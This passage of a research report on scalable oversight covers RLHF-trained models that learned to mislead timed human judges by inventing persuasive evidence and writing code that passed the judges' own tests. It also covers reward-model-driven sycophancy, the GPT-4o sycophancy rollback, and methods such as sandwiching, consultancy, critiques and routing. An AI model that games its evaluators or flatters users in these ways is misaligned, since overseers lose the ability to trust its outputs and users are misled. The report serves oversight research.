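$$\pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the training. Suppose 20% of a model's answers to some question repeat an error, and the reward model scores those answers one point higher than the rest. Their share grows to 40% when $\beta$ is 1 and to 65% when $\beta$ is 2. If only 1% of the answers had repeated the error, their share would grow to less than 3% when $\beta$ is 1, so a model that already answers a question reliably has less to lose.

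### An experiment with timed judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the founding experiment on this gap, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Another small model wrote programs. Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, had decided the correct answers to the questions. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, 34 on average.

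For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot had checked each program with only two or three simple tests of their own.

They then hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the programs. The readers had three minutes per answer, with the passage in front of them, and the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. For 250 questions per task, the evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They earned more for correct verdicts.

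| Task and reward | Change in approval | False approvals, before and after | Judges' overall error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a drop of 1.8 points with the Arena reward. With the reward based on verdicts about arguments, approval rose by only 6 points while false approvals rose by 24, and the judges ended up wrong more than half the time. A small rise in approval can therefore hide a large loss in judges' ability to catch errors.

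The judges worked as hard as before, using the full three minutes on the questions both times and spending slightly longer on the programs after the model was trained. The trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued consistently for one answer, whereas the earlier model had sometimes switched to the other. Its programs were harder to read but passed the judges' own tests. One passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

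As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness instead of approval. Correctness rose and false approvals increased much less, which suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the problem.

### How much the experiment shows

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found from the code that the reward models were never given the passage, so they could reward a plausible argument but not check it. The model being trained got only the start of the passage. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Without that information, a model can't learn to answer correctly, and its main way to earn reward is to be persuasive.

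Chandna and colleagues re-ran the training with the Arena reward and first reproduced the pattern in which reward rose but accuracy did not. They then supplied the full passage, switched to a newer model that could read it, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the new model with the shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

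Wen's team replied that limited information is realistic, because human judges often can't check a long source either. That is a fair defence of giving the reward model little information, but a weaker defence of hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer. The paper presents its set-up as standard practice without mentioning that the passages were cut. Its results are therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people.

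They are better evidence of what happens once a model has learned to persuade. The human judges had the passage and still approved many more wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or re-run the other two set-ups. They found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were cut short and that programs had a tight length limit, which may explain some of the dense code. The experiment is probably most relevant where a model can't easily win approval by being right, such as on tasks near the limit of its ability.

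### Sycophancy

A model is sycophantic when it puts agreeing with or flattering a user ahead of accuracy or sound judgement. It might confirm a mistaken calculation, abandon a correct answer when the user objects, or praise a poem because the user wrote it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes research in which AI systems endorsed people's behaviour in personal conflicts more often than other people did, even when the behaviour was unsafe or unethical.

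Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favour replies that agree with a user's mistake. For each factual question, in which the user suggested a wrong answer, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. Picking the best-scoring of several ordinary replies then made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. This usefully extends Wen's experiment because short factual questions don't depend on a missing passage. But every question contained a planted mistake, so the 30–40% figure doesn't apply to ordinary requests.

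Raters may prefer replies that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this preference is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. They haven't tested this, but chatbot users who give feedback are usually rating replies to their own prompts.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

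Before release, the standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't mention sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI decided the positive results outweighed the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

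OpenAI also used thumbs ratings as one measure in its trials with users. A trial that relies on the same kind of feedback as the training is a weak check, because a model that has learned to please users will do well on both. OpenAI's account is its own early assessment, and it doesn't isolate how much the new reward contributed.

Naveed and Fain (November 2026) published a more controlled measurement in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They created four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini, by giving it different instructions. They measured each version's accuracy on neutral questions and on questions where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one version and rated it on five-point scales.

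| Instructions | Accuracy, neutral questions | Accuracy under pressure | Respect, relative to first row | Satisfaction, relative to first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 53% | 82% | – | – |
| None added | 54% | 60% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 54% | 45% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 54% | 9% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People rated the most accurate version significantly lower than the other three, and their ratings did not clearly separate a version that was right 60% of the time under pressure from one that was right 9% of the time. A developer therefore can't use user ratings alone to judge how well a model resists pressure. The ratings don't show that people prefer wrong answers, because they came from discussions of opinion, where there was no right answer. The instructions also changed the model's tone along with its willingness to agree,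 so a version that disagreed more warmly might have scored better.

### Re-checking the judges with experts

To find out whether approval has drifted from correctness, a team needs more accurate verdicts than its usual judges can give. It should save copies of the model before, during and after training and have each copy answer the same prompts. The judges then approve or reject the answers under their usual conditions. For each copy, the team draws one random sample of approved answers and one of rejected answers, and gives both to experts who have ample time to check them.

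The experts need the full source material and any useful tools, such as a way to run code. They shouldn't know which copy wrote an answer or what the judges decided. They should work out their own answer before reading the model's argument, because it could mislead them too. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs can also be fooled.

Suppose the judges approved 78% of 10,000 answers after training, and experts re-check 200 approved and 200 rejected ones. They find that 62 of the approved answers (31%) and 145 of the rejected ones (72.5%) are wrong. The team has to weight these shares by how often the judges approved and rejected answers:

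$$\text{false approval rate} = \frac{0.78 \times 0.31}{0.78 \times 0.31 + 0.22 \times 0.725} \approx 60\%.$$

The margin of error is about 5 points either way. If the team pooled the 400 answers, it would find that the judges approved 62 of 207 wrong ones, or 30%. That matches the true rate before training in the earlier example, so the team would conclude that nothing had changed. Pooling gives the wrong figure because rejected answers make up half of the sample but only 22% of all the answers judged.

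The team should track both the false approval rate and the share of approved answers that are wrong, because the two can move in opposite directions. If correctness rose from 60% to 80% while the false approval rate rose from 30% to 60%, the share of approved answers that are wrong would fall from 18% to 14%, even though the judges would be missing twice as large a share of the errors.

False approvals can also rise simply because a model improves. The questions it still gets wrong tend to be harder, and judges miss more errors on hard questions. Wen and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing false approvals only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. A team can do the same if experts check the model's answers to the same random set of questions before and after training.

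### Finding what wins approval

If false approvals have risen, the team can compare the wrong answers that judges approved with those they rejected, checking features such as length, quotations, statistics, a confident tone and agreement with the user. A feature is suspect if judges approve answers that have it more often than equally correct answers that don't, and if it becomes more common during training.

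The team can test whether the feature causes the approval by making two versions of the same wrong answer, one with the feature and one without, and showing them to different judges. For example, the health service might take a reply that wrongly tells a patient to wait and add an invented quotation from a clinical guideline to one version. If nurses approve that version more often, they are trusting the quotation without checking it. To test for sycophancy, the team can ask the model the same question with and without the user's mistaken belief. Software can check that quotations appear in the source, and the team should also run programs against tests that the judges didn't write.

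Looking inside the model is not yet a substitute. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own model.

Once a team knows which feature is winning undeserved approval, it can change the judges' instructions or subtract a penalty from the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. Applying this penalty requires a program that reliably detects such agreement, and training may teach the model to exploit the program's mistakes. The team should therefore repeat the expert check on new prompts after any repair, and keep the experts' verdicts out of training.

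At half an hour per answer, checking 400 answers takes 200 hours of expert time for each version of the model. A team might do the full check only before and after training, with smaller samples in between. It should also decide beforehand how large a rise in false approvals would stop a release. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials look good.

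## Testing an oversight method against known answers

Experts can find out how often judges approve wrong answers and whether a method for helping judges makes this less common. The usual design is sandwiching, which tests an oversight method on tasks that experts can check but the judges cannot. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. The name refers to the AI's position between people who are less capable than it at the task and people who are more capable. In one of Cotra's examples, people who can't program try to get a model to write code as well as it would after training by software engineers.

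### How sandwiching works

Suppose the health service wants to know whether call handlers, who have no clinical training, could check the model's advice with some form of AI help. It collects 200 patients' messages for which doctors can determine the right advice, and drops any on which the doctors disagree. It then checks that call handlers working alone do clearly worse than doctors, and that the AI's answers draw on knowledge the handlers lack but still contain mistakes.

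The handlers then judge the advice using the method under test. The doctors take no part in this stage, and the handlers can't use notes or instructions that the doctors wrote, because the method is ultimately meant for questions that no expert can settle. The service uses the doctors' answers only for scoring, after the handlers have given their final verdicts.

In Cotra's full version, the less expert people also train the model until they are satisfied with it. Experts then compare it with a model trained under their own supervision. If it falls short, the researchers revise the method and start again. Bowman and colleagues describe the aim as a method that people could use correctly on the first attempt, with no experts to catch their mistakes.

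Most experiments leave out the training and use questions that already have an answer key. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses experts because its task, software development, has no single right answer. Non-experts steer the model, and experts who took no part in the work judge how closely the result matches what the non-experts wanted.

### What to compare the method with

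A judge's accuracy with a new method means little without comparisons.

| Comparison | What happens | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The judge answers without AI help | Whether the method adds to what the judge knows |
| AI alone | The AI answers, with the best prompt the testers can find | Whether the judge adds anything to the AI |
| Deference baseline | The judge always accepts the AI's answer | Whether judging is better than simply trusting the AI |
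| Consultancy | One AI argues for an answer that the testers assign | Whether the judge can resist a persuasive case for a wrong answer |
| Open consultancy | One AI chooses an answer and argues for it | Whether the method is better than just asking the AI for advice |

Testers usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, and this makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of arguments for right answers and 60% of arguments for wrong ones. With a consultant who is wrong half the time, the judge's accuracy is

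$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 65\%.$$

If the AI chooses its own answer and is right 75% of the time, the same judge scores

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.4 = 77.5\%.$$

A new method that gave 72% accuracy would beat consultancy by 7 points. It would still be worse than open consultancy, and worse than accepting everything the AI said.

Real judges do poorly under consultancy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), their accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, no real change. Instead of having a separate group of judges work alone, that experiment asked the judges beforehand for their beliefs about the general topic, which requires fewer participants but isn't quite the same as asking them the question. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) recounts that when the consultant was a person, many of the judges' errors arose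 because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) object that beating the consultancy baseline may only show that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time.

Consultancy is still useful. Good models are seldom wrong on questions with known answers, so an experiment in which the AI chooses freely may contain too few wrong answers to show how judges handle them. Testers can get the benefits of both designs by reporting accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong. Readers can then calculate overall accuracy for an AI of any quality, as in the two sums above, if judges would treat its arguments in the same way.

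Open consultancy also has a harder and an easier form. In the harder form, which Roger proposed in *Open consultancy* (2024), the AI is trained to make its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used an easier form, which let the AI choose its answer but didn't require this training. Later experiments have mostly used the easier form too.

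### People who chat with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues ran the first test of Cotra's proposal in 2022, using a simplified version. They chose the simplest method available, letting participants chat with a language model that often made mistakes. One group answered questions from MMLU, a benchmark of school, university and professional exam questions. Another answered questions from QuALITY about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Each participant answered 100 four-option questions with the model and a different 100 without it.

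| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| AI alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four people with the AI | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the AI outscored both the AI alone and people alone by about 10 points or more. They reported asking for specific facts before asking the whole question, restarting the conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself, and asking it to quote the passage that contained the answer.

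The experiment was small, with five people working on each task. The researchers excluded one person from each group who had scored 84% or 89% without help, well above the AI. This made sense because sandwiching needs judges who lack something the AI can supply, but it also made it harder to observe cases where the AI doesn't help. The margin of error on a score near 75% from 100 questions could be as much as 8.5 points, and having only four people per group adds further uncertainty.

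Participants also saw the correct answer after each question. They don't seem to have learned much from this, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves. But seeing the answers meant they didn't have to judge for themselves whether the method was reliable enough to use, which is one of the hardest parts of real oversight. They might have judged badly, because when the combined vote gave 99% confidence in an answer to an exam question, that answer was right only 81% of the time.

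### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, suggest a less encouraging explanation for these results. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the others. If a person knows a share $k$ of the answers, and the AI is right with probability $a$ on every kind of question, this strategy gives an accuracy of

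$$k + (1-k)a,$$

which is $k(1-a)$ better than the AI alone. A person who knows 20% of the answers gains 5 points over an AI that is right 75% of the time, but only 1 point over an AI that is right 95% of the time.

A person's corrections add less accuracy when the AI is stronger, even if the person catches the same share of its errors. Suppose a weaker AI gets 25 out of 100 questions wrong, and the person corrects 5 of those answers and accepts 20. A stronger AI gets 5 wrong, and the person corrects 1 and accepts 4. The false approval rate is 80% both times. Even a perfect judge could add only 5 points to the stronger AI's accuracy, so a small gain doesn't prove that a method has failed. Testers should also report the share of the AI's errors that judges catch. For people who rely on their own knowledge, that share would probably fall too, because a better AI will already know most of what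 they know.

The formula fits the exam questions remarkably well. If people guessed evenly among four options whenever they didn't know, an unaided score of 57.2% means that they knew about 43% of the answers. Had they deferred to the AI on the rest, they would have scored

$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.572 \approx 76\%,$$

compared with the 75.4% they actually scored. The match could be partly luck, since the AI was probably better than average on the questions that people knew, which would lower the prediction. But it shows that Bowman's result on these questions doesn't require any skill at detecting the AI's mistakes.

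Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of this strategy in Bowman's records. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a correct answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. A second dataset from the same team showed a larger gap, 3.6 against 5.8. If participants had succeeded mainly by cross-examining the AI, one might expect more messages in the conversations that ended correctly. This is only suggestive, though, because people probably ask more about harder questions, and they could have done even worse on those without asking.

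The explanation fits the reading task less well. The length of the conversation made no difference there, and the formula predicts about 72%, 5 points below the actual score. Participants could search the story for a quotation or an unusual word that the model had mentioned, so they probably checked some of what it said.

### Questions that the judges couldn't answer alone

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which prior knowledge would help very little. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The assistant was an OpenAI model from 2023, which the paper calls GPT-3.5 in some places and GPT-4 in others. The researchers had already asked it the questions directly, and it had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly. Participants knew that it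 was usually but not always right, and their instructions included the questioning techniques that Bowman's participants had found helpful.

The judges' accuracy rose from about 55% before the conversation to 71% afterwards. This was a large improvement, but 71% is still below the deference baseline of 75%, which they would have reached by accepting everything. The difference between 71% and 75% was statistically significant.

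Each person had one question that the AI had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 people still ended up with the right answer to it. In 20 of these cases, the AI had switched to the right answer and argued for it. In 40 others, people had got the AI to contradict itself or pieced together the answer from what it told them. Those 72 corrections raised accuracy by about 9 points. But judging from the overall score, people failed to accept about 18% of the AI's correct answers, which lowered accuracy by about 13 points. An oversight method has to help judges both reject wrong answers and accept right ones, and a test that counts only the errors they catch would miss the larger loss of accuracy here.

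Half of the participants also read two arguments written by the AI, one for each answer, before the conversation began. This made them more cautious about accepting the AI's original answer. Someone who began at 50% confidence and shifted by the average amount would have ended up 74% confident in that answer, compared with 83% for someone who hadn't read the arguments. Participants who read the arguments were also more accurate when the AI was wrong, but Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison, so another experiment is needed to confirm it. Across all the questions, the arguments didn't significantly improve final accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without.

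People and AI often work poorly together. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and reports two recent studies in which the main limit was how the AI assisted people and which questions they received, rather than their own accuracy.

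### When research makes people surer of a wrong answer

The participants in that experiment could consult only the AI and spent about seven minutes on each question. For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw an answer and an argument from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half of them also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could research to check its answer.

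The list didn't help. People who received it averaged 73% and the others 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so better suggestions might have worked. Another ten people answered the same questions by searching the web without seeing any AI answer, and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. This doesn't show that the AI's answers lowered anyone's score, because the group was small and the researchers hadn't assigned people to it at random.

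More worryingly, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. This was also true of the 39 people in the second wave, who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Confidence rose more when GPT-4 was right, so the research was of some use, but good research should on average make people less sure of a wrong answer.

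Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, favour and remember information that supports what one already believes. An argument for a wrong answer usually contains many true statements. If GPT-4 makes six claims about a contract and only the last is false, a person who checks the first three may come to trust the conclusion, even though those checks could not have exposed the error.

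This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. GPT-4 may have got some questions wrong because web sources are misleading, and those sources would mislead people too. A stricter test would have one group research each question before seeing the AI's answer and another group research it afterwards, then compare how confident each group became in the wrong answers. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier research in which teams did worse when the AI gave its answer and reasons before the person had tried the problem.

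The order of events also matters outside the laboratory, where a nurse who checks the health service's model will normally see its reply first. Even if the service hid the reply, a nurse who knows the model is usually right might guess what it was. Recchia and colleagues therefore want oversight methods tested on judges who already lean towards the AI's answer. They add that their results apply to the simple methods they tried, and are little evidence against scalable oversight in general. In the first version of their paper, from 2025, they said they knew of no published test in which any method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model.

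### Does the method reward the truth?

A judge's accuracy can be a misleading measure of an oversight method, even when it is high. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a method called OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore be over 90% accurate on these problems, even though the judge checks nothing.

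They propose measuring how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth. The testers run the method twice on each question. In one run the AI argues for the true answer, and the judge gives that answer a probability $p_T$. In the other it argues for a false answer, and the judge gives that false answer a probability $p_F$. The agent score difference is

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_T - \log p_F.$$

If the judge believes the truthful AI with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the score is about 0.29. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they don't have to add up to 1. A positive score means an AI trained to persuade this judge would get more reward by telling the truth. OpenTrust scores zero because the judge believes both versions completely.

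Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with the small model GPT-4o mini as judge and stronger models arguing. They replaced the logarithms with a squared-error score, which equals $2(p_T - p_F)$ and has a maximum of 2. The judge alone scored 1.24, which here means an AI would be rewarded for agreeing with what the judge already thought. When the judge read a single argument, the score was almost the same, at 1.23. When the judge could question a consultant, it fell to between 0.28 and 0.37. Debate scored highest, at about 1.4.

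The researchers conclude that questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. That may be right, but the consultants had different instructions from the AIs that wrote single arguments, so the questioning may not be the only cause. The judge was also one small model working on 100 easy problems, which is a poor guide to how people would behave.

The agent score difference works better for evaluating methods of training an AI than methods of checking its work. In the example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, telling the truth scores higher than lying, yet the judge still leans towards believing the lie. Anyone who relies on the verdicts also needs to know the false approval rate. An average can hide rare cases in which lying scores very well, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst scores too. The measure also assumes that a model told to argue for a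 false answer does so about as well as one that is actually trying to deceive.

### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

Every test in this section needs questions with known answers, but scalable oversight is meant for questions whose answers aren't known. Anyone who uses a method on such questions has to assume that its success in the tests will carry over.

The assumption could fail because the AI changes. Many of the people who caught the AI's errors in Recchia's first experiment did so because it contradicted itself. This wouldn't work on a model that is consistently mistaken or skilled at deceiving people. The assumption could also fail because the questions get harder. Testers can look for early signs of both problems by repeating an experiment with stronger models and harder questions, and checking whether judges still catch the same share of errors. They can also include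 questions that nobody can answer yet but whose answers will become known later, such as what will happen to a patient. A method that works in all these tests deserves more trust, though even the hardest test questions will be ones that somebody could eventually answer.

Some questions may never have an agreed answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of how relevant an experiment on one AI model is to whether another is scheming. Many oversight methods would break a large research question into smaller ones like this, on the assumption that a person can judge each one correctly. The paper argues that breaking up the question still helps if every part is easier to judge than the whole. But where experts disagree about a part, testers have no agreed answer to check judgments against, and good results on law exams and school mathematics are weak evidence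 that judges would get it right.

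## Helping human judges with critiques and evidence

Researchers can also use tests with known answers to compare different ways of helping a judge. Suppose a nurse is checking a reply in which the health service's model tells a patient to wait until Monday. An AI assistant could write a critique pointing out that the reply ignores the patient's blood thinners. It could show evidence, such as a passage from a clinical guideline, or set out its reasoning. It could also give a verdict that the reply is unsafe, perhaps with 70% confidence. Or the service could send nurses only the replies on which the AI has low confidence, and accept its verdict on the rest.

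### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

A person over-relies on an AI when they follow it into an avoidable error, and under-relies on it when they get a case wrong by rejecting or ignoring correct help. To measure both, testers randomly assign judges to work with or without help on cases with known answers. They then score the cases the AI got right separately from those it got wrong.

| Correct verdicts | AI right (80 cases) | AI wrong (20 cases) | All 100 cases |
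|---|---|---|---|
| Judges without help | 56 | 12 | 68 |
| Judges with help | 72 | 6 | 78 |

Help raised judges' overall accuracy by 10 points, but on the cases the AI got wrong, their accuracy fell from 60% to 30%. Over-reliance therefore added a net six errors. The help may, for instance, have misled judges on nine of these cases and corrected them on three. Under-reliance accounted for eight errors, on cases the AI got right but judges with help still got wrong.

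Let $a$ be the share of cases the AI gets right, $g$ the points that judges gain on those cases, and $l$ the points that they lose on the others. The overall change in accuracy is

$$a\,g - (1-a)\,l.$$

In this example, the gain is $0.8 \times 20 - 0.2 \times 30 = 10$ points. If the AI were right on only 60% of cases and judges responded to it in the same way, the gain would be zero, so testers should report $g$ and $l$ separately.

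### Critiques written by models

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had people look for flaws in summaries of passages. Some people also saw up to eight critiques from a language model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The writers of some summaries had planted a flaw that was hard to spot. People found these planted flaws 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them.

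The writers of those summaries also judged whether each criticism was valid. They accepted 71% of the criticisms from people with help and 73% from people without it. But people with help made more criticisms, averaging 0.96 valid ones per summary instead of 0.62. These figures imply that they also made more invalid ones, about 0.39 per summary instead of 0.23. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that a model may recognise a poor answer without explaining what is wrong with it, which would limit how much a judge can learn from its critiques.

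Two years later, another OpenAI team trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find bugs in programs written by ChatGPT (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the programs and described each one, so that raters could tell whether a critique had found it. The team then used the raters' scores to train CriticGPT by RLHF.

For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' Python programming experience also wrote critiques. They spent about 50 minutes on each program and could run it. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

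CriticGPT also invented more bugs and made more trivial complaints than people did. Contractors working with it wrote critiques that were about as complete as CriticGPT's own and more complete than those of contractors working alone. They invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT but more than people without help. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added new ones, so they helped mainly by filtering out false alarms. This filtering is useful because a judge who believes an invented bug is real may reject a good program.

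A longer critique is more likely to mention the real bug, and also more likely to mention a false one. To control this balance, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda h,$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $h$ is the number of passages the critique complains about. A higher $\lambda$ favours longer critiques. They don't know which setting would help raters most, and they didn't test whether ratings made with CriticGPT's help would train a better model.

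They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, reviewers who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating that much for only 6% of the answers first rated flawless. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of critiques, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and some critiques may have persuaded reviewers of faults that weren't there.

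*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that critiques from weaker models improved stronger models' performance, though poor critiques reduced the benefit. This is encouraging for anyone who would rather trust a simple critic than a powerful one, but improving a model's answers is a different task from helping a person judge them.

Giving judges the same critique may also make their ratings less independent. In a small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper after reading the same AI-written critique, and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The shared critique may have drawn the scores together, but four ratings are far too few to establish this. A larger study could test it by giving some judges the same critique and others different ones.

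### Sending people only the uncertain cases

In their fact-checking study at Google DeepMind, Jain and colleagues combined help for judges with routing, which means choosing which cases go to a person. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini models gave to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label was the reference answer.

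The AI fact-checker split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. The researchers discarded badly formatted attempts and took the majority verdict of the rest. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining attempts that agreed with this verdict, so if 20 out of 32 agreed, its confidence would be about 63%.

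The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and crowd workers' pooled ratings were right on 80.6% (84.7% according to an appendix). But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the pooled ratings. Jain and colleagues therefore used people's verdicts on those 280 sentences and the AI's on the other 1,638. In a later run, people judging the uncertain sentences also saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, and their pooled verdicts were right 84.5% of the time.

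If $q$ is the share of cases that people judge, $h$ their accuracy on those cases and $a_q$ the AI's accuracy on the same cases, routing changes overall accuracy by

$$q\,(h - a_q).$$

Here $q$ is 280/1,918, or 14.6%, so the gain is about 1.6 points without help and 3.5 points with evidence, which matches the counts.

| Who judges the 280 uncertain sentences | Right, of those 280 | Right, of the other 1,638 (AI's verdicts) | Overall |
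|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 169 | 1,513 | 87.7% |
| People without help | 200 | 1,513 | 89.3% |
| People with search results and quotations | 237 | 1,513 | 91.2% |

The published figure for the last row is 91.3%, and rounding accounts for the difference. Even perfect judges would have raised the total only to 93.5%, because the AI made about 125 of its roughly 236 mistakes with higher confidence, and under this scheme no person would have seen those.

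### Which displays misled people

To find out what to show people, Jain and colleagues compared nine displays against giving no help, using different crowd workers for each. The results below are for single ratings of the 280 sentences. The 45% follows from figures the paper gives, but isn't stated in its text.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
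|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and a verdict | 86% | about 45% |

Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict helped them most when the AI was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was only slightly higher than with no help. Adding a confidence level to this display didn't prevent over-reliance, and neither did a bonus for accurate work. People also over-relied on a verdict shown with only a confidence level. A verdict alone also lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, but not significantly.

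Search results without selected quotations made little difference in either column, and neither did two AI arguments for opposite verdicts. People may have ignored the results and arguments. The arguments were also very long, and the researchers hadn't trained the model to argue both sides.

Of the nine displays, only search results with quotations significantly raised overall accuracy on these sentences, from 67.3% to 73.3%. A difference this large would arise by chance 2.3% of the time if the display had no effect. But with nine displays, the probability that at least one would reach that level by chance is about 19% if the comparisons are independent, so the result needed confirmation.

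### What practice changed

In a third wave, Jain and colleagues drew on the same pool of raters, many of whom had more practice by then. Single ratings without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. Routing still helped. Overall accuracy was 90.3% when unassisted people rated the uncertain sentences and practically the same, 90.5%, when those people saw evidence. The fullest display, which had evidence, reasoning, a verdict and a confidence level, reduced the accuracy of single ratings on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

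Practice may also explain much of the earlier rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. The run that reached 91.3% was open to people who had taken part before, and it had no unassisted group for comparison. Single ratings made with evidence in that run were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences, only one point better than the 74.1% that practised raters later achieved without help. The benefit of routing is better established, because it appeared in both the first and third waves.

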